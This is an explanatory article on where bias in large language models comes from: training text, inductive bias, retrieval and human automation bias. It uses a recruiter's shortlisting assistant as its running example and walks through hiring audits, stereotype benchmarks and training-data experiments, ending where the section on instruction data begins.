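# Sources of bias in large language models: training data, inductive bias, retrieval and automation bias

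## What bias means here, and the parts of a language-model system

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Companies use such models in chatbots, search tools and software that sorts documents. These systems sometimes treat groups of people, languages or viewpoints unequally, which is usually called bias. But the word has several meanings, and the unequal treatment can come from the text the model learned from, the way it learns and generates text, the documents the system looks up, or the way people use its output.

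For example, a recruiter might use an assistant of this kind to shortlist job applicants. The recruiter describes a vacancy, and the assistant searches the firm's stored applications, passes the best matches to a language model, and returns a ranked list with a short note on each person. Suppose there are 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and the shortlist includes 60 people from one group and 45 from the other. The selection rates are 12% and 9%, a gap of three percentage points.

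Four people at the firm explain the gap differently. A data engineer blames the text the model learned from, which linked one group more often with skilled work. A machine-learning researcher thinks the model learned a convenient rule, such as a preference for unbroken work histories, when other rules fitted its data just as well. The engineer who runs the search software points out that some applications never reached the model. The head of recruitment suspects that recruiters approve whatever appears at the top of the list. Any or all of them may be right.

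Disputes over bias have already reached the courts. In June 2026 a US federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, which makes hiring software (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Official guidance tends to focus on training data as the source of bias. The UK government's *LLM Bias* attributes it mainly to human-written training text, but also warns that users may trust automated recommendations without scrutiny.

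### Four senses of the word

In statistics, bias is systematic error, measured as the expected value of an estimate minus the true value. If the assistant scores applicants' ability out of 100 and its scores are five points too high on average, its bias is +5. If every score is too high by the same five points, the applicants' ranking does not change.

In everyday speech and in law, bias usually means unfair treatment of a person or group. Researchers in machine learning use the same word for a learner's preference among generalisations that fit its data equally well. Psychologists use it for a predictable error of human judgement. (Engineers also call certain adjustable numbers inside a neural network "biases", a usage with no bearing on fairness as such.)

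In practice, a model can show discriminatory bias without statistical bias. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but that depends on what counts as the true value. Suppose the firm's managers favoured one group for twenty years, and a model learns to predict whom they would have hired. Its predictions may match the hiring record perfectly and still reproduce the favouritism. An error appears only when the predictions are compared with a different measure, such as how well the rejected people would have done the job.

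A more neutral word for the unequal treatment itself is "disparity", meaning a systematic difference in how a system's outputs, or the decisions made with them, treat groups, languages or viewpoints. A disparity can be measured, but calling it unfair is a further judgement that needs a reason. If a shortlist for a Portuguese interpreter has a higher proportion of people from Portuguese-speaking families than the applicant pool, few would object. The same shortlist for a bookkeeping job would need explaining.

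Inductive bias is a machine learner's preference for some generalisations over others. A model needs it to learn anything beyond the examples it is given, and it is not unfair by definition. A model that treats "led a team of six" and "managed six people" as nearly equivalent is generalising, and the applicants benefit. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, compare bias in this broad sense to a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is an expectation held before seeing further evidence. They regard it as a problem only when it persists despite contrary evidence or is applied where it was not meant to be. In the recruiter's case, it matters when the preferred rule affects the groups differently. A rule that rewards unbroken employment may predict past hires as well as a rule about skills does, but it disadvantages applicants who took time out to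 raise children, most of whom are women.

Much the same is true of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. A recruiter who approves the assistant's ranking without opening a single application will miss its mistakes. If the mistakes fall evenly across groups, the firm hires worse bookkeepers, but no group loses more than another. If the ranking favours one group, the recruiter's decision will favour it too. Over-reliance can even narrow a gap between groups if the assistant's ranking is less biased than the recruiter's own would have been.

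### From training text to hiring decision

The system behind the recruiter's assistant has six parts, and an application can gain or lose at any of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Anything the model learns about names, occupations and places at this stage is a by-product of learning to predict text, not the result of training on a task such as judging job applicants.

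Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, preferences or rewards. People or other models compare candidate answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. The model's makers can use this stage to discourage stereotyped replies, but it can also introduce the raters' tastes and blind spots.

The index and the retriever handle search. The index stores the applications in searchable form. To search it, many systems use an embedder, a model that turns queries and documents into vectors (lists of numbers) so that similar ones can be matched. The retriever compares the vacancy's vector with each application's vector and returns the nearest applications, usually up to a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50, the applicant ranked 51st is excluded, however fair the language model is.

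The generator is the language model that writes the answer. It receives the recruiter's request and the retrieved applications, and produces the ranked list and the notes token by token. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with documents fetched from a collection and placed in the model's input. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) divides a RAG system into its document collection, retriever and generator, and treats each as a separate place where social bias can arise.

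The interface determines what the recruiter sees: ten names or fifty, a score to one decimal place or none, the full application on the same screen or three clicks away. It involves no learning, but it affects how easily anyone can check the model's output.

The final part of the system is the human decision, which may differ from the model's recommendation. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of selecting candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automated matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters working by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the automated ones, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. People may choose less fairly when a biased system advises them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a résumé-screening experiment in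 which 528 participants followed a race-biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that, without the system, people in the experiment selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The 90% figure is the top of a range and does not describe the average recruiter, but the contrast is reason enough to examine the human decision separately from the model.

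The four explanations at the firm correspond to four sources of disparity, which enter at different parts of the system.

| Source | Definition | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data inheritance | A disparity the model has because its training text contained a matching pattern or gap | Pretraining and post-training of the generator; training of the embedder |
| Inductive bias | Whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well | Every part that learns, so the generator and the embedder |
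| Retrieval bias | A systematic skew in which documents a system indexes, finds and ranks for a query | Index and retriever |
| Automation bias | People's tendency to rely on automated output too much and to discount evidence against it | Human decision, with the interface as an influence |

The rows overlap because some describe a place in the system and others describe a cause. The embedder is the clearest example. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models on résumé search in 2024, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of their comparisons. This is retrieval bias because it happened during retrieval. But an embedder is a trained model and may well have inherited the preference from its training text, so the same result can also be training-data bias. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs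 to know both where the bias occurs and what causes it.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) gives an earlier, related classification. It distinguishes preexisting bias, which comes from society and its institutions; technical bias, which comes from the system's constraints and design; and emergent bias, which appears once people use the system in a real setting. In these terms, training-data inheritance is largely preexisting bias, and inductive bias is largely technical. Automation bias fits less neatly because it appears only in use, as emergent bias does, but the human tendency behind it is older than the software.

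Hovy and Prabhumoye give a finer breakdown, specific to language processing, with five sources of bias: the data, the annotation (the labels people attach to the data), the input representations, the models, and the research design. The ratings that people supply during post-training are a clear successor to annotation, and input representations include the vectors an embedder produces. Their list has no separate entry for a live document search or for the person who acts on the output. A recruiter's assistant involves both, so a list of sources for such systems has to include these parts outside the model.

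### Matched pairs

Real applicants from two groups may differ in experience, location or the jobs they apply for, so a gap in raw shortlisting rates does not show that the system responded to group membership. The standard remedy is to compare matched pairs of applications that are identical except for a signal of group, usually the name. Economists used this method on human employers long before researchers applied it to software. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

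Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to fourteen language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. Within a pair, education, work history, age and gender were the same and only the first and last names differed. Each model, in the role of a hiring manager, answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for one profile at a time. Their measure is the callback gap:

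gap = (share of White-named profiles with "yes" − share of Black-named profiles with "yes") × 100

Pairs in which both profiles get the same answer cancel out, so the gap depends only on the discordant pairs, those with one "yes" and one "no". For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White-named profile alone succeeded in 953 pairs and the Black-named profile alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To test whether chance could produce this split, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which subtracts one from the difference between the two counts, squares the result and divides it by the sum of the counts. This gives 509²/1,396, or about 186, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

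None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. So "language models prefer White applicants" fairly describes one 2023 model on this test but not the later models. Gao and colleagues describe the 2023 gap as larger than the gap among human employers, citing 1.6 points within employers from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters with about 83,000 applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect in the same experiment as 2.1 points, and by that figure the 2023 model matched human employers.

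A small net gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave the two profiles different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but the net gap was only three points because most of the changes ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. Individual names also carry associations with class, age or region, and the model responded to names far more often than its average leaning towards one group would suggest.

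Results also depend on which output the tester examines. In the gender version of the audit by Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 onwards favoured women for callbacks or showed no gap. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés, completed each in twelve versions (two genders by six racial or ethnic groups), and asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Every model gave the male version a higher average salary estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The recommendations for women used warmer adjectives and fewer that suggest drive and initiative. The suggested jobs differed only slightly in how far they leaned towards management.

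The two studies don't clearly contradict each other, because their pairs differ in different ways. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title, pronouns and some descriptive wording, so that a woman might be "empathetic" where a man was "decisive". In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they kept the descriptive wording the same. The male name, title and pronouns then raised the salary estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Some of the original gap was therefore a response to the adjectives. That response can fairly be counted as part of the problem, since real résumés and references do describe men and women differently, but it is a separate finding from the effect of names.

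Matched-pair tests hold everything except the group signal constant, so they cannot detect a rule that works through something else. An assistant that marks down career breaks will treat "Emily" and "Ryan" alike when both have the same break, pass the test, and still shortlist fewer women. US law makes roughly this distinction between disparate treatment, where decisions intentionally disadvantage a protected group, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice has a discriminatory effect. A name-swap test mainly measures whether the model treats candidates differently because of the signal itself, and it cannot establish intent. A firm also needs to examine actual shortlisting rates, taking qualifications into account. Audits of this kind usually query the language model directly, so they leave out the search that comes before it and the recruiter who uses its output.

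### The BBQ question test

A different kind of test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most familiar one, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering). Its 58,492 multiple-choice questions cover nine social categories, including age, gender, race and religion, plus two combinations of categories.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an item about a board meeting that started late because a man and a woman had not arrived. The question is who the secretary was, and the options are the man, the woman and "unknown". This version is ambiguous, so "unknown" is correct, and a model that picks the woman has relied on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes. Now "the man" is correct, and the question tests whether the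 model uses evidence that contradicts the stereotype. The disambiguated version also exposes a model that always answers "unknown", since it would get every ambiguous question right but every disambiguated one wrong.

Parrish and colleagues added two further controls. They paired each question with its opposite, such as who is bad at mathematics and who is good at it. A model that tends to answer "the girl" to either question will give one stereotyped answer and one counter-stereotyped answer, which cancel out. They also swapped the order of the two people, because word order can affect a model's answer.

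For ambiguous questions, the score that Zhang and colleagues use is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped answers, divided by the number of questions. Take 100 ambiguous questions, with 30 stereotyped answers, 18 counter-stereotyped and 52 "unknown":

score = (30 − 18)/100 = 0.12

The original formula looks different but gives the same result. Parrish and colleagues first compute the lean among answers that name a person, 2 × (30/48) − 1 = 0.25, and then multiply it by the error rate, 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, which again gives 0.12. In general, with S stereotyped and C counter-stereotyped answers out of N, the first factor is (S − C)/(S + C) and the second is (S + C)/N, so their product is (S − C)/N. The scale runs from −1, where every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, where every answer follows it.

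The single score should be reported with the model's accuracy. A model with 12 stereotyped answers, no counter-stereotyped ones and 88 "unknown" also scores 0.12, although it errs far less often and always in the same direction. A model that guesses between the two people every time could score zero without ever giving the right answer. Sample size also matters. If the 100 questions are independent of one another, the calculation that gave 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 11²/48, or about 2.5, for a split of 30 to 18. That is below the 3.84 threshold, so chance could plausibly explain the split.

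For disambiguated questions, Zhang and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy when the evidence contradicts the stereotype from its accuracy when the evidence agrees with it. A model that gets 88% right in the first case and 94% in the second scores 0.06. For the models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021, now long obsolete, the two accuracies differed by up to 3.4 percentage points, and the models did much worse on ambiguous questions. Parrish and colleagues caution that a score near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased, and that their questions cover only stereotypes current in the English-speaking United States.

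Which of these tests a firm should run depends on the harm it is worried about. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that many did not explain what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, to whom, or why. They separate allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers typically imagined that stereotypes would later lead to unfair résumé filtering, but did not test this.

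The three-point shortlisting gap in the recruiter's assistant is a possible allocational harm to applicants who never hear from the firm. A note that praises a woman's warmth and a man's decisiveness is a representational harm even if both get an interview. BBQ measures stereotyping in answers to short questions, so a good BBQ score is weak evidence about who reaches the shortlist.

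## Bias learned from the text a model is trained on

The data engineer at the recruiter's firm blames the training text for the disparity in shortlisting. The disparity counts as training-data inheritance only if it matches a pattern or gap in that text and changes when someone alters that pattern and retrains the model.

A match between a model's output and its training corpus can, on its own, mislead readers about which pattern the model learned. Suppose "he" is the usual pronoun for plumbers in both. The model may have learned this from sentences about plumbers. But if "he" is the more common pronoun throughout the corpus, the model may use it for any occupation it has seen little text about. The model would have learned the bias from the corpus in either case, but rewriting the sentences about plumbers would help only in the first.

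The second condition can be met even if the disparity remains. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard causal test, which counts a property of the data as a cause if a controlled change to it measurably changes the model's behaviour. The behaviour may persist in a weaker form, and it may have other causes.

If a model learned a bias from its training text, the bias in the text should match the model's in size as well as direction. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that each stage of post-training made the OLMo 3 model more likely to assume that a person was a woman. The fine-tuning text contained more female than male words, but the 7.7% surplus was too small to explain the shift.

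Neither condition depends on whether the corpus is accurate. If most nurses in a country are women and the text reflects this, a model that usually describes nurses as women has still inherited the pattern.

### Associations, gaps and filters

Training text can bias a model through skewed associations, thin coverage or filtering. An association is skewed when the text links a trait, job or opinion to one group more often than to others. If "engineer" appears mostly near "he", the model learns that link. Most research on bias learned from training text concerns skewed associations.

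Thin coverage means the corpus has little text by or about a group, or little in its language. This leaves the model ignorant about the group rather than teaching it a stereotype. Nadkarni and colleagues showed how closely learning depends on coverage, using simple facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and many intermediate versions. When they replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact with unrelated text in one stretch of training, the models failed to learn those facts in that stretch. When they moved documents mentioning both halves into an earlier stretch, the models learned more of the facts early. By the same logic, an assistant whose corpus hardly mentions a polytechnic in Ghana may treat its diploma as unremarkable, though a recruiter in Accra would be impressed.

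Before training a model, developers filter raw web pages to remove abuse, pornography and junk, and their choice of filter affects which people the remaining text mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, then ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted mentions of named people before and after filtering. A list of obscene words that developers have used as a filter removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Some of this removal was intended, as pornographic actor was the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often among Western women.

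Quality filters, which keep pages resembling a trusted source, had the opposite effect. One filter, which favored pages similar to those Reddit users had recommended to one another, removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of the mentions of Western women. It was also poor at removing harmful text, keeping 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

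The imbalance in the raw pages was much larger than any the filters added. Women accounted for about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, the word list lowered that share to about 21.2%, and the Reddit-based quality filter raised it to about 24.7%. Their method recognises only people with Wikipedia entries, so it cannot show what filters do to text by or about everyone else.

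### How next-token prediction stores an association

A language model learns which words go together through a very large number of small corrections. Suppose the corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 80 continue with "she" and 20 with "he".

At each sentence, training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake costs a lot. If p is the probability of "she", the correction pushes the score for "she" up in proportion to 1 − p when "she" is the next word, and down in proportion to p when it is not. Over the 100 sentences, the total push is:

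80 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 80 − 100p

If the model starts at p = 0.5, the total is +30, so training raises the probability until the pushes balance at p = 0.8, the frequency in the corpus. A model that gave the two pronouns equal chances would predict this text less well.

Few sentences recur word for word in the training text, but the model processes all of them with the same weights. A weight update from "the nurse finished her shift" therefore also changes how the model handles "nurse" in other sentences, including ones not in the corpus. Which sentences it treats as similar depends partly on inductive bias. The training loss does not distinguish stereotypes from grammar or facts. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that stereotypes are simply frequent co-occurrences, and that models learn them through the same signal that teaches them fluent language.

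To test this idea, researchers need a measure of how strongly a corpus links two words. Raw counts are misleading because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Suppose a corpus consists of one million short passages. "Nurse" appears in 2,000 of them, "she" in 100,000, and both words in 800. The probability that a passage contains both is 0.0008. If the words were independent, it would be 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.0002. The ratio is 4, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4 = 2. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means that they do so less often.

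If "he" appears in 200,000 passages, 400 of them with "nurse", the ratio is 0.0004/(0.002 × 0.2) = 1, and the PMI is zero. "Nurse" appears with "she" twice as often as with "he" in raw counts, but four times as often relative to chance, because "he" is the more common word. PMI is of little use for detecting thin coverage, because the counts for a rarely mentioned group are too low for a stable estimate.

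### Comparing a corpus with its model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared gender associations in the Dolma corpus with those in text generated by OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female terms, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the share of female terms in Dolma was also lower than women's share of the occupation in US employment statistics.

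They then had the model complete 23 openings for each of the 220 occupations, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". With four settings for random sampling and 50 completions each, this gives 220 × 23 × 4 × 50, or 1,012,000 texts. Adding two instruction-tuned versions of the model brings the total to just over three million. They counted a text as male or female only if all its gendered words were of that gender, and left out the rest.

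In the base model, which had only been pretrained, women's share of each occupation correlated strongly with their share in Dolma. The correlation held across prompts and sampling settings.

The model's output also had a stronger male skew than the corpus. For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in the corpus from women's share in the output, and then take the average. The base model's average is −8.52 percentage points, which means that women appeared less often in its output than in the corpus, where they were already scarce. Thaler and colleagues call a positive result amplification of bias and a negative one de-amplification, so this result counts as de-amplification even though the male skew grew. Women's share rose in only one of 22 occupational sectors, cleaning, by 2.69 points. The distance from an even split between men and women, measured on a scale from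 0 to 0.5, was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the base model's output.

Thaler and colleagues call the amplification slight in one place and significant in another. Part of it may come from how they counted. The corpus figure uses gendered words within sentences, while the output figure uses whole texts and excludes mixed ones. Suppose 30% of pronouns are female in both the corpus and the output, and each text contains two pronouns chosen independently. Then 9% of texts are wholly female and 49% wholly male. Excluding the mixed texts makes women's share 9/58, or about 16%, even though the share of female pronouns is the same in the corpus and the output. In real text, pronouns often refer to the same person and so agree, which makes the effect smaller, but it could still account for some of the 8.5 points.

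Researchers have found a similar match between training data and models' political views. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in open training datasets. This skew correlated strongly with the stances of most base models. But different pretraining corpora contained very similar stances on eight policy issues, so a model's views could match those in a corpus it was not trained on. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and those in their post-training data.

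### When the bias appears

Yahia and colleagues tracked the relation between corpus and model during training by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of sentence pairs that differ in a few words. For example, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

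OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs before training. Its score rose to 58.1% after 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, and to 59.7% by the end of pretraining. Nearly nine-tenths of the rise therefore occurred in those first 130,000 steps. The overall score changed little during mid-training and post-training.

A score of 50% is not always the right baseline. The untrained model scored 20.7% on the religion pairs. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so it presumably favours whichever sentence splits into fewer tokens for its length. Pretraining more than doubled the religion score, to 43.2%, which is still below 50%.

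Yahia and colleagues then tested whether the model's preferences followed the corpus. For each sentence pair, they calculated the PMI between the group word and the stereotyped term, and subtracted the PMI between the group word and the alternative. A positive difference means the group word is more strongly associated with the stereotyped term in the corpus. They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They controlled for word frequency and sentence length, since a model may prefer a sentence simply because its words are common.

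Before training, this difference did not correlate positively with the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards it did, on both benchmarks, in OLMo 2 1B and in Pythia 1B, a model from another open family. In OLMo 2 1B, the correlation rose sharply early in pretraining and then levelled off, much as the bias score did. The models' general language ability improved over the same period.

The shared timing is weak evidence by itself, because a model learns many things at the same time early in training. The comparison across sentence pairs is stronger evidence, because the model preferred the stereotype more often in pairs where the corpus favoured it more, and a general improvement in language ability would not explain that pattern.

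Some biases appear later in training. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, asked the larger Pythia-6.9b whether a person in a sentence was male, female or of unspecified gender. The model became better at answering "male" than "female" only after about 80,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Stopping there would have lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7% and nearly closed the gap, to 0.05 on their measure instead of 0.73. An older stereotype score barely changed at that point. The point at which a bias appears therefore depends on the model and the test. The 7% figure applies to OLMo 2 1B on sentence pairs.

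### Changing the text and training again

All the evidence from Dolma, the political corpora and the checkpoints concerns the match between corpus and model. Testing the second condition requires an intervention, and researchers have carried out several.

Nadkarni and colleagues altered the text used to pretrain OLMo 2. They took early checkpoints of the model in two sizes and found professions for which it relied on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun referred to. In the next stretch of training text, they changed the pronouns in every document that mentioned those professions, from "he" to "she" or the reverse, and left everything else unchanged. They trained the model on the altered stretch and compared it with a copy trained on the original. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both sizes, for male-dominated and female-dominated professions.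 They ran each condition three times because hardware noise made results vary slightly between runs on identical text.

In their experiments on facts, removing only the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact reduced learning, but accuracy stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above a simple guessing rule. The model may have learned the rest from earlier text or from indirect links between documents. Support for a stereotype may be just as scattered across the training text.

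Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) studied a different bias, the preference for "us" over "them", in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. In four web corpora of the kind used for pretraining, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 69% higher after "They are". Most of the models showed a bias statistically similar to the average in this human-written text.

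They then trained twelve of the smaller models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of being positive were 86% higher for "We are" sentences than for "They are" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 82% higher for "They are" sentences. Afterwards, the figures were 361% and 550%. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, the 361% figure means that if 20% of "They are" sentences are positive, about 54% of "We are" sentences are.

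To find out which part of the text was responsible, Hu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, seven times. One run used all the posts. The others kept half or none of the positive "We are" sentences, the negative "They are" sentences, or both. Halving one kind reduced the biases only slightly, and removing it completely reduced them further. Removing both kinds returned both biases to about their original level or below it, and the preference for "us" almost vanished.

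This is much stronger evidence of inheritance than a correlation, because adding the biased text increased the bias, removing the same text reduced it, and the two runs were otherwise identical. But the experiment used further training as a substitute for pretraining. A small model that finishes its training on a concentrated set of partisan posts may absorb their bias more strongly than a large model trained on similar posts scattered through trillions of words. The removed sentences were also exactly the kind that the test measured, and most stereotypes do not appear in such an easily recognised form.

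### What cleaner data can do

The interventions suggest cleaning the text before training, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective measures against bias must act during pretraining. They also compared 25 models that had the same design and amount of training and differed only in their data recipe, meaning the sources, mixture and filters used to build the corpus. The results give little support to any simple way of reducing bias by changing the data. The table shows the overall percentage of stereotyped preferences before and after five of the recipe changes.

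| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.2 → 56.3 | 61.0 → 60.4 |
| Dolma without FLAN, a collection of instruction examples | 56.2 → 55.3 | 61.0 → 61.4 |
| Falcon and Common Crawl text, top 10% by a quality classifier | 56.1 → 59.8 | 61.7 → 63.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the same classifier | 59.2 → 57.3 | 61.9 → 62.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by a classifier for educational value | 59.2 → 52.0 | 61.9 → 60.0 |

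Removing Reddit text from the training data brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions and hardly changed the overall scores. Each overall score has a margin of error of more than two points either way, and the margin is about five points for a score based only on the 320 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. Random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. The improvement on gender and the disagreement on race may therefore both be partly noise. The race scores may also disagree because the two benchmarks contain different sentences about race, and removing Reddit could weaken some stereotypes while strengthening others.

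Mixing two corpora did not produce predictable results either. On StereoSet, a model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0%, and one trained only on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, scored 61.9%. The mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%, higher than both, whereas it would have scored between them if each corpus contributed bias in proportion to its share. The quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one corpus and lowered it on another, so its effect depends on the corpus.

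These comparisons meet only part of the definition of inheritance. They changed the training data, and some of the scores changed as a result, which shows that the bias depends on the data. But removing Reddit changes millions of associations at once, along with the topics and style of the text. No one has shown which of those associations matched the stereotypes in question, so the comparisons don't show what the model inherited.

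The filter for educational value provides the strongest evidence for curation. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by about seven points, well outside the margins of error, and the StereoSet score by two points, which is within them. The remaining pages may contain fewer stereotypes, or a model trained on textbook-like prose may handle the informal sentences in the test less well and so have weaker preferences between them. Running the same models on a task such as résumé screening would help distinguish between these explanations.

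Rewriting text is more precise than removing it, but it can overcorrect. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports the results of training BERT, an early Google language model, on sentences with the gendered words swapped. An extra phase of training on only the swapped sentences weakened the links between gender and profession most, but sometimes reversed them. Training from scratch on both the original and the swapped sentences was less likely to reverse the links, but also weakened them less. In one comparison, the association weakened for gendered words such as "he" and "she" but not for first names. Almost every job application includes a first name, so a developer who tested a recruiter's assistant only on pronouns would miss the association that matters most for that use.

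Later correction can still help after a model has learned a bias early in training. In a 2023 experiment, Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns late in pretraining and found that this reduced gender bias. Nadkarni and colleagues report that their own results are consistent with this finding.

The clearest successes came from changing one known pattern in the training text and then measuring the bias it was supposed to cause. Making a corpus "cleaner" is too vague a goal. A developer who wants a fairer hiring assistant would do better to start with a particular disparity, such as lower ratings for applicants with certain names, find the text that might contribute to it, and compare models trained with and without changes to that text. The comparison should include other groups, since the Reddit result shows that an improvement for one group may not extend to another. If the problem is too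 little relevant text, removing text cannot help, and the developer has to find more.

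## What later training changes and what it leaves in place

After pretraining, developers train the model behind a recruiter's assistant further, partly to stop it repeating stereotypes. This later training could correct a bias the model learned in pretraining, add another, or change only the situations in which the original bias shows. Researchers have found signs of all three. There is most evidence for the third, which a firm can easily miss when testing its assistant.

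Post-training often has three stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good replies. Preference training uses comparisons between candidate replies. Training on verifiable rewards gives the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reinforces correct answers.

Preference training usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the standard formula for the result:

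tuned probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

The reward is a score for the reply, β sets how much the score counts, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. When two replies to the same prompt are compared, Z cancels out:

odds after = odds before × exp(β × difference in reward)

Suppose a pretrained model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" four times as often as with "he". If raters care only about clarity and politeness, both continuations receive the same reward and the ratio stays at four to one. To make the pronouns equally likely, the reward for "he" would have to be higher by (log 4)/β, or about 1.39/β. In this idealised case, preference training does not change behaviour that raters do not score. Real training only approximates the formula, and it can shift unscored behaviour because all prompts share the same weights.

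The scores can carry a bias from pretraining. They often come from a reward model, a language model retrained to predict people's preferences. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher than those built on Meta's Llama did, and ranked words about success and skill lower. In one pair, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variants of "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in this way. Even if a developer collects ratings from a balanced panel, the scores can therefore still depend on which pretrained model the reward model was built on.

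### Exchanging the instruction data

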